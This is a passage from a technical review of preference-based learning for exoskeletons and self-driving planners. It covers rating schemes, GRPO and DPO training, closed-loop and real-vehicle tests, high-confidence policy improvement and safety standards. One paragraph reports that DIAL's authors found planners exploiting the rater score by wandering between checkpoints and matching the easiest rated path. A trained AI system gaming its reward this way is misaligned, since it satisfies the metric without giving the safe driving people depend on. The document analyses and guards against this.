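| Liu and colleagues | All settings cut off at bounds fixed at the start | Breaks every 15 minutes, under two hours a day |
| Baek and colleagues, ankle | Peak torque of 8 to 20 newton-metres | At least five minutes' rest between speeds |

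The main texts of the six studies mention no harness, handrail or emergency stop, and they don't report how many times participants stumbled. The laboratories may well have had the usual safety equipment, but readers can't tell how much the participants' safety depended on it.

Tests run after the search can also exceed the limits set for it. Ramella and colleagues kept the torque at or below 8 newton-metres during the search because stronger pushes might cause discomfort or a marching gait. To test a preferred pattern afterwards, they raised or lowered its peak by 2 newton-metres. The average preferred forward push was 6.8 newton-metres, so the increase could take it to 8.8, above the original limit. They don't mention whether the software prevented this.

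### From able-bodied volunteers to people with paralysis

*ROIAL*, which mapped three people's gait preferences on Atalante, describes the device as designed for people with motor complete paraplegia, who can't move their legs. But its three participants, like the nine in the CoSpar and LineCoSpar studies, had no disability, which is common in the field. *A Biomimetic Treadmill-Driven Ankle Exoskeleton* (2025) argues that ankle-exoskeleton research has shifted towards helping able-bodied people and neglected the practical obstacles to using the devices with patients.

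The method relies on the wearer feeling the difference between two gaits. Many people with a spinal cord injury have little feeling in their legs and may have to judge by what they feel in the upper body, so their answers could be less consistent. Noisier answers slowed learning in the simulations for *ROIAL*, and a longer search is harder on someone who tires easily or whose skin is vulnerable to pressure. An able-bodied wearer can also tense up or take a corrective step when a gait feels wrong, which a paralysed wearer can't do. Tucker and colleagues expected the preferences of people with paraplegia to differ from those of able-bodied wearers. The Caltech group has since found preferred gaits for two people with motor complete paraplegia, so the approach is feasible, but two people are too few to establish how often it works.

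Even able-bodied people disagreed about what kind of stability felt good. A walker can keep its weight over its feet throughout each step (static stability) or rely on its motion to stay upright (dynamic stability). All of Atalante's gaits were dynamic, but some were closer to static walking than others. In the LineCoSpar study, a formula that favours static stability predicted every one of one person's choices, while a formula that favours dynamic stability predicted only one in eight. For another person, the dynamic formula was always right and the static one was right half the time. Tucker and colleagues write that the dynamic formula captured the preferences of five of the six people, but by their own figures it did better than chance for only three. The gait library keeps these differences from becoming dangerous by fixing the minimum stability before anyone expresses a preference. The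 hip devices have no equivalent check, and no study of them measured whether a comfortable push made stumbling more likely.

Comfort may also conflict with treatment. Tucker's *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Robotic Assistive Devices* lists pressure relief and better circulation among the benefits of standing and walking for people with complete paraplegia. A gait that a wearer likes enough to use every day could provide more of both. But for someone relearning to walk after a stroke, the most comfortable setting may be the one where the exoskeleton does most of the work of walking, while recovery may depend on the patient's own effort. Liu and colleagues propose feeding clinicians' evaluations into the model alongside the patient's answers. They haven't tried it, and their formula has no rule for what to do when the two disagree.

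## Driving planners trained on people's ratings

A self-driving car's planner chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. Teams at Waymo, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities have trained planners on judgements of such paths. A car that drives the way its passenger likes also affects cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers, whereas an exoskeleton setting affects mainly its wearer.

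Most of the evidence comes from recorded driving scenes. The planner proposes a path for one moment in a recording, and a program scores the path without any car driving it. In simulation, a virtual car follows the path, while the other traffic either moves as it did in the recording or reacts to the virtual car. Only two of the studies below used a real vehicle, and neither trained its planner on ratings.

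### Learning an aggressive style from takeovers

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, a method for adapting a planner to a driving style. The planner is a diffusion policy that takes camera images, laser scans and the car's recent movements, and outputs eight positions over the next four seconds. A planner that imitates all drivers learns mainly the most common behaviour, such as waiting behind a slow cyclist. The team wanted their planner to drive more aggressively.

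Labelling driving styles by hand was inefficient, so the researchers started from moments when a human driver had taken over from the car. They sorted these takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find similar situations in a large archive of driving. Automatic rules then picked out the frames where the driver changed speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, such as overtaking in the opposite lane.

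A takeover shows that the driver disliked what the car was doing, but not that the driver's alternative was safe. A driver who finds the car too cautious may be right or just impatient.

Nobody compared pairs of paths for the training itself. The reward measures how closely a planned path follows the one that the aggressive driver took:

reward = −0.5 × (average gap along the path) − 0.5 × (gap at the final position)

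### Comparing eight paths with one another

For each scene, the planner generates eight paths and a program calculates their rewards. Each path's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose there are four paths instead of eight, with rewards of −0.5, −1.0, −1.5 and −3.0. The average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.94, so the advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training makes the first two paths more probable and the last one less probable. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the group's average as the expected result, so it doesn't need RECAP's value model.

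Like RECAP's tags, the advantages are only relative, so the least dangerous of eight dangerous paths still gets a positive advantage. The division also makes the advantages as large when a group's rewards differ by hundredths as when they differ by whole points.

TrajHF adds an imitation term to the loss. The program samples paths from a frozen copy of the original planner and trains the new planner to remain likely to produce them. Li, Ren and colleagues explain that without this term, the planner might lose some of its general driving ability, because the aggressive clips are few compared with the original training data and a hand-written reward captures only part of good driving.

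They gave the term a weight of 0.001. A weight of 0.1 preserved more variety among the planned paths but left them further from the aggressive drivers' paths, with an average error of 1.18 compared with 1.12 at 0.001. Removing the term raised the error only to 1.13. The team ran this comparison only on aggressive clips, so it doesn't show whether the term served its purpose of protecting ordinary driving.

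All tests of the preference training used logged scenes. On ordinary clips, the training reduced the average error from 1.04 to 0.91. But the error of the best candidate path in each set rose from 0.37 to 0.58, because the candidates had become more alike.

Five professional annotators also compared the tuned planner's paths with the original planner's in 199 scenes, without knowing which was which. They judged the tuned planner as good or better 75 per cent of the time. A planner that simply imitated the aggressive clips scored 65 per cent. Ties count for both planners, so two identical planners would each score 100 per cent. The team had picked scenes where the original planner clearly departed from the desired style, and the annotators judged style, not safety.

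TrajHF's best-known result is a score of 94.0 on NAVSIM, a simulator in which the other traffic replays a recording. Human drivers score 94.8, and *DriveZero* (2026) has since reported the first planner working from raw sensor data to beat them. The planner that earned TrajHF's score had not trained on Li Auto's ordinary driving data, and it chose among 100 candidate paths after filtering out unsuitable ones. TrajHF describes no aggressive tuning for that test, so the score is not good evidence that the tuned planner drives safely. Li, Ren and colleagues did not test the tuned planner in a vehicle.

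### How Waymo's raters score a path

People made a broader judgement for Waymo's dataset. With *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the company released 4,021 driving segments showing rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over. From a sample of 6.4 million miles, an automatic search kept 0.1 per cent, and people then discarded about 70 per cent of that.

For each segment, a person finds the earliest moment when the problem is visible. A model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and a program narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Raters then choose three to score, at least one of which must show good driving. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults.

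Under the basic rule, a path loses as many points for one safety fault as for one needless braking and one inefficient manoeuvre combined. On the published scale, 6 is the minimum score for a safe and feasible path, yet a path whose only recorded fault is a safety fault could still score 8. The score depends a lot on how severely raters use their discretion.

The rater feedback score then measures how close a planner's path comes to the rated ones. For one rated path with s points, the score at a given time is

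score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

To find d, the program divides the sideways gap between the two paths by a sideways tolerance and the lengthwise gap by a lengthwise tolerance, then takes the larger result. For a car going at least 11 metres per second (40 kilometres an hour), the sideways tolerance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. The lengthwise tolerances are four times as large. At walking pace, all these tolerances are halved.

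Suppose raters gave one path 10 points, and the planner's path is 0.8 metres to the side of it after three seconds and 2.7 metres after five. The first gap is within the tolerance, so the score at three seconds is 10. The second is 1.5 times the tolerance, so the score at five seconds is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If neither of the other rated paths gives a higher value, the planner gets the average of the two scores, 6.6.

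No plan gets less than 4. A plan that turns right when all the rated paths turn left gets a 4, and so does a reasonable path that no rater considered. By contrast, the simulator challenge described in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) gives zero to any scene in which the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

Xu, Lin and colleagues argue that ratings are still better than the alternatives for rare situations. Scoring a planner by its distance from the recorded path penalises other sensible choices, and a rule-based score may penalise a car for swerving off the road to avoid a crash. Ratings also give different results from the distance measure, since some submissions that stayed close to the recorded path had low rater scores and some that strayed further had high ones.

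### Training on the ratings

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) reports an 11.94 per cent gain in this score on logged scenes. The planner generates 12 paths, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, uses camera images and a map-like view to pick the best one. This gives 11 pairs, each matching the preferred path with one of the others. The planner then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, the method already used on robot arms.

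| Training | Rater score |
|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 |
| Pairs from the vision-language model only | 7.44 |
| Imitation of people's top-rated path | 7.84 |
| Imitation, then pairs from human ratings | 8.01 |
| Imitation, then pairs from the vision-language model | 8.16 |

Imitating the path that people rated highest accounted for 0.55 (63 per cent) of the total gain of 0.87. The model's labels added the remaining 0.32.

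These labels worked better than human ones, which is surprising because the paths Gemini chose scored only slightly higher on average than the planner's own top-ranked paths (7.30 against 7.23). Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that the number of comparisons explains the result, since Gemini's labels gave 11 pairs per scene and the human ratings gave at most three. They didn't test equal numbers of pairs, so the result doesn't show that Gemini judges driving better than people do.

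The tuned planner was also less cautious in at least one scene. When a jaywalking pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, the earlier versions held back, while the tuned planner proceeded more briskly. The team presents this as more human-like driving.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rater score itself as the reward, with the same group-relative update as TrajHF. Its method, DIAL, addresses a weakness of that update. A planner trained on one recorded path per scene tends to generate near copies of that path. The copies all get nearly the same score, so comparing them shows little about which manoeuvre people prefer.

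DIAL therefore asks the planner for two paths under each of eight intentions, so that the 16 paths include real alternatives. The intentions are cruising, accelerating, decelerating, making a U-turn, and turning or changing lanes to either side. Before the planner was trained on any ratings, using the ratings to pick the best of 128 such paths gave a score of 9.14, compared with 8.13 for the path the car actually drove. Four other planners stayed below 8.13 even with 128 attempts.

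Lu and colleagues trained on 338 logged sequences and tested on 100 others, where the score rose from 7.70 to 8.21. Versions that used only one intention per scene peaked at 7.99 or lower and then got worse. Lu and colleagues chose which version to report based on scores on the same 100 sequences, so 8.21 is somewhat optimistic.

They found two ways for a planner to exploit the rater score. The score uses only the positions after three and five seconds, so a path can wander in between. It also counts only the best match among the rated paths, so a planner can learn whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. They therefore trained with a reward that compared positions every second and averaged over the rated paths, giving more weight to higher-rated ones. Training with the standard score instead lowered the result from 8.21 to 7.99. In one of the single-intention versions, the score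 kept rising on the training scenes while it fell on the test scenes, a typical sign of reward exploitation.

VL-DPO's and DIAL's scores can't be compared directly with Waymo's public ranking, which uses hidden scenes and averages results for 11 types of situation. The best published result found on that ranking is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). The next best in that paper's comparison is 8.079. In November 2026, *SWIFT* (2026) reported 8.005, the highest score for planners that also predict how the scene will develop.

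Training on ratings contributed little to the top score. Seo and Joa used an existing planner, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before choosing a path. They left the planner unchanged and trained only a small controller that sets how strongly the written reasoning influences the path. On 358 logged scenes held out from training, the controller raised the score from 8.24 to 8.30.

### Labels from safety rules

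*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gets its preference labels without asking anyone to rate a path. Its starting point is that imitation treats errors of the same size alike. If a human driver brakes hard behind another car, stopping two metres short of where the driver stopped is usually harmless, but stopping two metres past that point may cause a collision.

They give each of 8,192 standard paths a combined score for its closeness to the human driver's path and its NAVSIM result. NAVSIM calculates

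result = N × D × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

where N is 0 for a collision that is the car's fault and D is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. A clean path with a progress of 0.8 and full marks otherwise gets 0.92. If the same path causes a collision, it gets 0.

After a first round of training on these scores, the program samples 1,024 paths per scene. The preferred path is the one with the highest combined score. The rejected path is the one closest to the human driver's among those with a NAVSIM result below 0.3, so each pair contrasts a good path with a dangerous one that resembles the human driver's.

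In NAVSIM, this raised the planner's score from 88.8 to 90.0. Rejecting the path with the worst combined score instead gave 89.3, so choosing near misses helped. In the first round, training on the rules alone made the car advance faster but cause more collisions than training on both signals, so the human path was useful for safety as well as style.

Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula can't capture every risk. The simulator also limits how good the labels are, because the other cars in it keep to their recorded paths even if the planner pulls out in front of them.

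### When the car's own actions change the scene

Each rating applies to one plan from one recorded position. When driving, the car carries out part of a plan, senses its surroundings again and makes another plan from its new position.

A planner that drifts sideways by 0.3 metres every second at 40 kilometres an hour would be 0.9 metres from the ideal path after three seconds and 1.5 metres after five. Both gaps are within Waymo's tolerances, so the plan gets full marks. If every later plan adds the same drift, the car will be 3.6 metres off after 12 seconds, about the width of a lane. A good planner would correct the drift, but a test on logged scenes can't show whether this one does, because every scene starts with the car where the recorded driver had it.

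Other road users also react to what the car does. Suppose the recorded car waited behind a cyclist while a van approached in the opposite lane. A rater can see that a quick overtake would have cleared the van, because Waymo's labelling tool shows each proposed path against what the other road users did in the recording. But nobody overtook the cyclist in the recording. With a car alongside, the cyclist might wobble or move out to avoid a pothole, and the planner would then need to make a second good decision from the wrong side of the road, which the rating of the first path doesn't cover.

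The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of tests that measure distance from a recorded path, since these often don't show whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes. Waymo compared its ratings with results from closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. The path with the highest rater score also did best in simulation 82 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the path closest to the recorded one.

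DriveDPO shows that a planner can perform very differently in the two kinds of test. Its planner scored 90.0 in NAVSIM, but in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, it completed only 30.6 per cent of 220 routes in time and without a traffic violation. An older planner completed 30.0 per cent. The two simulators use different scenes and scoring rules, so the difference between the scores doesn't measure how much worse the planner drove in Bench2Drive.

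Seo and Joa also ran a closed-loop test, with a controller trained on recorded driving instead of ratings. The car neither left the road nor caused a collision in 262 of 300 simulated scenes, compared with 252 for the unchanged planner. Each planner drove each scene once, and a difference of ten scenes could be chance.

### Tests in real vehicles

For *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a published planner, ReCogDrive, on a real road in November 2026. One version was from before reinforcement learning on a simulator's score, and the other was from after. They used a full-size electric van with a safety driver and a speed limit of 4 metres per second (14 kilometres an hour). Both versions chose a new path every 0.8 seconds using a front camera, and the same software steered the van along the path in both cases.

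The main route was 144 metres long with a left curve. The versions drove in pairs, in random order, and neither the safety driver nor the operator knew which was running. A drive ended when someone used the brake, steering or throttle, or when the van stalled or ran out of time. The reinforced version got further into the curve in all six pairs. If the versions were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. Neither version completed the curve in any pair, so testing in the simulator had identified the better version but had not shown that it could drive the route.

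A planner that improves in one place may also not improve in another. In the team's simulated experiments, some planners improved on scenes from the cities where they had been trained but got worse in Boston, where they hadn't. Even an evaluator that made no errors on the familiar scenes would have kept 8 of 15 such updates. Huang and colleagues recommend running a separate evaluation on data that the training process can't access, and replacing the old version only if the new one clearly does better there.

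In the other vehicle study, *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Tianjin University trained a vehicle directly on campus roads among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The vehicle started with an untrained policy, and a human driver could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. When the driver took over, the algorithm gave the human's action a value of 1 and the vehicle's rejected action a value of −1. It then used these values to estimate values for the moments without a takeover.

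Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is about 2.8 hours, though the team reports about two. At first the vehicle moved almost randomly and the driver had to take over often. Takeovers became less frequent, then increased again around the halfway point, when the team added more traffic. After 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its training route alone, and it later drove a second route too. The team doesn't give a success rate over repeated drives.

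This is trial and error on the physical machine, with the human driver preventing the worst errors. In a simulated version, training with takeovers scored 32 on a safety measure that adds one for each collision, compared with about 7,400 for a similar algorithm without a human. Even 32 collisions would be far too many on a campus. The simulator's human supervisors used a gaming wheel and a screen, and a driver in a real vehicle would probably be more careful.

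The TrajHF, VL-DPO and DIAL papers, which involve Li Auto or Waymo, report no vehicle tests. They therefore do not show whether either company uses planners trained this way in its vehicles, or what speed limits, path checks or fallback systems would apply if it did.

### Assertive passengers and other road users

In Li, Ren and colleagues' examples, the tuned planner moves into the opposite lane to pass cyclists or pedestrians, and does so faster than it did before tuning. A passenger in a hurry may like this, but the cyclists and pedestrians bear much of the risk, and neither the takeovers nor the annotators' comparisons recorded their opinions.

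Developers have handled this conflict in several ways. Li, Ren and colleagues rely on the imitation term to preserve normal driving and on a filter that removes unsuitable paths before the car chooses one. Shang and colleagues object that TrajHF aligns style without explicitly considering safety, so they include safety in the preference labels. Waymo has trained raters, rather than passengers, mark down both unsafe and overly timid paths. These approaches combine safety and efficiency in a single preference or score, so a large enough gain in efficiency can in principle outweigh a small loss of safety.

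A fourth answer keeps the two apart. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025), the planner finds the path with the lowest cost among those that satisfy fixed constraints. The passenger compares two driving styles at a time, and the answers change only the weights in the cost. One of the constraints limits how hard the car may brake or accelerate while turning:

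(acceleration / its limit)² + (cornering force / its limit)² ≤ 1

A path that uses half of the permitted braking and 90 per cent of the permitted cornering scores 0.5² + 0.9² = 1.06. This exceeds the limit of 1, so the planner rejects the path even if the passenger likes fast bends.

This resembles the exoskeleton studies, where wearers could choose only among gaits that engineers had already checked. It also has a similar drawback, because the passenger has to sit through unpleasant settings while the program searches. Theiner and colleagues reduce this by starting the search with comparisons from a virtual passenger based on recorded human driving, which count less than the real passenger's answers. In simulation, the program then found a good setting faster and tried fewer bad ones. They didn't test it with passengers in a car.

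Hard constraints are the most convincing of these answers because no preference can override them, but they protect only against the risks they specifically cover. A limit on cornering, for example, prevents skids but doesn't protect cyclists. Even if a rule keeps the car at least 1 metre from cyclists, a passenger's preference for brisk driving could reduce the usual gap from 1.8 metres to just over 1 without breaking the rule.

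## Tests and rules applied before a robot runs

An engineer can check a limit on cornering or force before the robot moves, because the limit is a number in the software. A policy trained on preferences is harder to check, because an engineer can't tell what the robot will do by reading the network's weights. The reward check from the drawer experiments can flag a bad reward before training, but someone still has to judge the finished policy.

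### Accepting a policy only if it passes

Brunskill (2019) says in *Lecture 15* of a reinforcement-learning course that a safe method of learning from recordings should guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that it won't replace the current policy with a worse one, where the user chooses δ. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh offered such a guarantee in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* for tasks with a known reward, but when a robot learns from preferences, the true reward is unknown.

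Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, extended the idea to that case. Their algorithm is called POSTPI, short for Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement. The user supplies a set of preference labels, a starting policy π_init and a value for δ. Write J(π) for the average total reward of a policy under the true, unobserved reward. The guarantee is then

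P(POSTPI returns a policy with J(π) < J(π_init)) ≤ δ

An algorithm that always returned the starting policy would satisfy this guarantee, so the guarantee is useful only if POSTPI also finds improvements reasonably often.

These methods search for a candidate policy and then test it, and the test should use data that the search did not use. Suppose a team tries 20 candidates that are all slightly worse than the current policy, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking better by luck. If the chances are independent, at least one candidate will look better 64 per cent of the time. If the team picks that candidate and tests it once on fresh data, the chance of accepting it is 5 per cent.

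A related method for language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), uses Student's t-test for this step. Suppose a score below zero is acceptable, and 100 fresh examples have an average score of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 1. The 95 per cent upper bound is −0.20 + 1.66 × 0.10 = −0.03, so the model passes. With the same average and standard deviation from only 50 examples, the bound is +0.04 and the model fails. The guarantee also assumes that the model will meet the same mix of situations in use as in the test, which is a strong assumption for a robot because its actions lead it into new situations.

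POSTPI also has to account for the many different rewards that can fit the same preferences. Suppose 100 reward functions fit equally well, and the candidate beats the starting policy under 96 of them. Its five smallest gains are −8, −4, −1, −1 and +1. With δ at 0.05, the value at risk is the fifth-smallest gain, +1, so the candidate passes. The conditional value at risk is the average of all five, −2.6, so a test based on it would reject the candidate. POSTPI optimises the value at risk, according to the summary in the Reinforcement Learning Journal's *Cover Pages* (2025), while an older method called PG-BROIL optimises the conditional value at risk. The choice matters on a physical robot because the value at risk limits how often a new policy is worse but not how much worse it may be.

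Tse and colleagues tested POSTPI in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated control tasks, and report that its guarantee held reliably. Researchers can check the guarantee against the true reward in a simulator, but with real people's preferences they would have to trust the model of how people choose. If that model has no input for the pressure on a person's skin, none of the 100 reward functions will account for it, and a policy that handles people roughly can pass.

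The guarantee also covers only one decision. If errors are independent, a team that trains in ten batch rounds, with δ at 0.05 each time, could have up to a 40 per cent chance of accepting at least one worse policy. If the starting policy is dangerous, a new policy that is no worse may still be dangerous.

POSTPI's bound includes a margin for error in estimating a policy's average reward from a limited number of runs, so the policy has to run somewhere before anyone can accept it. Without a good simulator, the options are to run it on the robot or estimate its performance from old recordings.

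### What old recordings can show

The basic way to judge a new policy from another policy's recordings is to give more weight to the runs that the new policy would be more likely to produce. The weight of a run is a product over all its steps:

weight = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_new(a₂ | s₂) / π_old(a₂ | s₂)] × …

The estimate is the average of weight times total reward. It is correct on average if the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take.

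The weights multiply across steps, so one recording can dominate the estimate. Suppose that at every step of one recording, the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action, for example 60 per cent instead of 50. After 50 steps, the recording's weight is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. If another 999 recordings each have a weight of 1, this one supplies 90 per cent of the total weight. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 recordings are equivalent to about 1.2 equally weighted ones. If that one run went well because the cloth happened to slide easily, the new policy will look excellent. Recordings on DeepMind's block-stacking arm lasted about 180 steps, and the same ratio would give a weight of about 180 trillion.

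A valid confidence interval based on such weights is usually too wide to support a decision. Recordings of human operators raise another problem, because the team has to estimate how likely the operator was to choose each movement.

Statisticians call this growth with the length of the run the curse of horizon. In 2022, Kallus and Uehara proposed a method that avoids the long product by estimating how often the new policy would visit each situation and the value of acting there. Those estimates can be wrong in situations that the recordings hardly cover. Another option is to add artificial recordings from a generative model, which can make the estimate of the new policy's performance more accurate but may also bias it. *PERRY* (2025) describes two ways to build valid confidence intervals when such recordings are added.

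Human judgements make the task even harder. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* notes that they are sparse, whereas a programmed reward is available at every step, and that they may depend on several underlying factors. A wearer's answer after a minute of walking may reflect the gait, a tight strap or tiredness, but the recording may contain only the gait.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2025) restricts which decisions the new policy may change. Its algorithm looks for improvements only in situations and actions that appear many times in the recordings. Three successes in three attempts would be weak evidence, because an action that works only 37 per cent of the time succeeds three times in a row about one time in 20. Three hundred attempts provide far better evidence. However, the policy can't improve in rare situations, which on a robot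 are often the dangerous ones.

Ranking several candidates is easier than guaranteeing that one of them is good, because an error shared by all the estimates doesn't change their order. This is one reason DeepMind's researchers could report reliable rankings from recordings alone, though guarantees remain difficult.

### Asking separately whether a movement is safe

Another approach is to collect better information about safety before training. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, first released in December 2025, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) ask people to choose the better of two clips and to mark each clip as safe or unsafe. A driver might prefer a quick overtake to a slow one but mark both as unsafe.

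Earlier methods trained one network to predict reward and another to predict danger, then searched for a policy with high reward and limited danger. Gong and colleagues object that small errors add up over a long task. If a network understates the danger by 0.01 at every step, its total will be 5 too low after 500 steps, and a policy meant to stay below a total of 10 may reach 15.

Their algorithm, PreSa, trains the policy directly, much as DPO does. Its safety loss works like KTO, which the cloth-folding study used, and treats safe clips as good examples and unsafe clips as bad ones. Weights compensate for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe labels. For example, if there are 900 safe clips and 100 unsafe ones, and the weights are set to balance the two groups, each unsafe clip counts nine times as much as a safe one.

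PreSa then learns from the comparisons while keeping the safety loss within a limit, which a multiplier on that loss enforces during training. The driving planners instead add safety and efficiency together. PreSa's limit applies to an average over the recorded clips, so a policy can meet it and still do something dangerous in a situation that few clips show. PreSa therefore doesn't replace a limit that works while the robot is moving.

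Gong and colleagues tested PreSa in simulation, using labels from programs and from people who judged simulated driving. They report that it learned safe policies with high rewards and did better than rival methods, including some that trained on the true rewards and costs. The rivals had to estimate long-run values from fixed recordings, which is where offline learning tends to fail, while PreSa only has to fit labels. Its better results therefore don't mean that labels contain more information than the true rewards and costs.

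Marking every clip takes work, and sometimes a team has only a collection of bad examples. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses a small set of runs that achieved their goal unsafely, such as drives through red lights, and a large set of successful runs whose safety is unknown. A network trained with the Bradley-Terry formula learns to assign a higher total cost to the known unsafe runs than to the others. The policy then imitates the large set, with a penalty for actions with a high predicted cost.

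Some runs in the large set are also unsafe, so some of the training comparisons are wrong. Burnwal and colleagues found that this did no harm in their simulated tasks, probably because the known bad runs were worse on average. They report an advantage of nearly 2.8 times over the best competing method. If drivers in the large set ran red lights as often as drivers in the bad set, the network would learn nothing about red lights from the comparisons.

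### Caution about movements that people rarely compared

PreSa treats every preference as equally reliable. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* that a policy should be conservative about behaviour that people have seldom judged. The usual way of fitting the Bradley-Terry model tends to encourage the opposite. If a clip has won its only two comparisons, raising its reward always improves the fit, so the labels set no upper limit on the reward.

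UA-PbRL uses a Beta distribution to describe the chance that a clip beats an average one. The distribution's two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. Suppose each clip starts with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, then clip A wins both of its comparisons and clip B wins 70 out of 100.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of beating an average clip | 0.75 | 0.70 |
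| Standard deviation | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Average of the worst tenth of the distribution | 0.35 | 0.62 |

A policy based only on the estimate chooses A, but one based on the worst tenth, the conditional value at risk, chooses B. UA-PbRL converts this uncertainty into a distribution of possible rewards for each movement, learns the distribution of total rewards that could follow each action, and trains the policy to do well at the low end of that distribution.

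Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two routes across a map. People usually prefer the short route to the long one, but runs along the short route vary so much that people have judged each version only a few times. The cautious policy takes the long route, where runs are nearly identical. In point mazes and robot-control tasks, UA-PbRL outperformed other methods, especially in the worst cases.

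However, the number of times people have judged a movement doesn't show whether it is safe. If hundreds of raters prefer a fast movement that slightly hurts the person being dressed, UA-PbRL will rate the movement highly with little uncertainty. A policy that avoids uncertainty may also avoid a gentle way of backing out of a snag if it appears in only three recordings. Shin and colleagues used uncertainty to decide which clips to ask people about next, which requires more labels but can correct both mistakes. UA-PbRL also provides no guarantee about the finished policy, so the policy still needs testing.

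### A few policies for many people

Testing takes many more sessions if every user has a different policy. Suppose a manufacturer wants 95 per cent confidence that an exoskeleton policy causes a fall in fewer than one session in 1,000. Even if nobody falls, that takes about 3,000 sessions, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Testing three policies would take 9,000 sessions, while testing 1,000 personal policies would take three million.

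Kim, Lee and colleagues address this regulatory burden in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026). They note that powered leg exoskeletons for medical use are Class II prescription devices in the United States, with requirements that include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Their method, PREC, trains a small number of policies, K, for groups of users with similar tastes. The manufacturer sets K and could choose a lower number where the rules are stricter.

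Each user marks a few recorded clips as good or bad. PREC first trains a network on everyone's recordings, without using the marks, to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. This produces a useful description of movement that doesn't depend on the noisy marks. PREC then alternates between assigning users to groups and fitting one reward model per group.

Suppose a user has marked three clips. Group 1's reward model gives the user's marks probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and group 2's gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are 0.504 and 0.12. If the groups are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to group 1 is 0.504 / 0.624, or 81 per cent, so PREC assigns the user to group 1. The user's marks then count fully when group 1's model is updated, and a little when group 2's is, so that the model of a group with few members doesn't overfit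 to their marks. Once the groups stop changing, implicit Q-learning trains one policy for each group on the shared recordings.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC with four simulated walking and running robots from D4RL. The clips were 50 steps long and came from a mixture of random, mediocre and expert runs. When each user gave only a few noisy labels, PREC did better than a single shared policy on three measures of overall welfare, and better than a separate policy for each user. The second result makes sense because each separate policy learns from only one person's labels. With plenty of labels from each person, the separate policies might do as well as PREC.

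People with unusual needs may lose out. If two wearers in 100 need a very slow start to each step and K is 3, they will probably end up in the nearest large group, where their marks have little influence. Suppose new policies raise satisfaction from 0.60 to 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 98 people and lower it from 0.60 to 0.10 for the other two. The average still rises to 0.69, but a measure based on the worst-off user would show the drop to 0.10. Kim and colleagues recognise that a single shared policy tends to serve minorities poorly. More groups would reduce that problem, but each extra group needs its own validation.

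A gait library also needs checking only once, but it has to contain a gait that suits the unusual wearer.

### Which rules apply at the end of 2026

Most of the rules for robots apply regardless of how a policy was trained. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It requires a risk assessment of the robot together with its tools and surroundings, and sets requirements for protective functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed and position. For robots that work beside people, it also covers the force and pressure of contact. A company can therefore replace a preference-trained policy and keep the same limits, provided the risk assessment still covers what the new policy does. For example, if the new policy saves time by swinging a blade past the operator, the company needs a new assessment even though the speed limit hasn't changed.

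ISO 13482 covers non-medical personal care robots, including machines that physically assist people. Its 2014 edition requires manufacturers to ensure that a robot's wrong autonomous decisions do not create an unacceptable risk of harm. For example, a dressing robot might keep pulling on a snagged sleeve because its reward model scored pulling as progress. The manufacturer would have to show that the risk of harm stays acceptable when this happens, so a force cut-off is better evidence than the policy's success rate.

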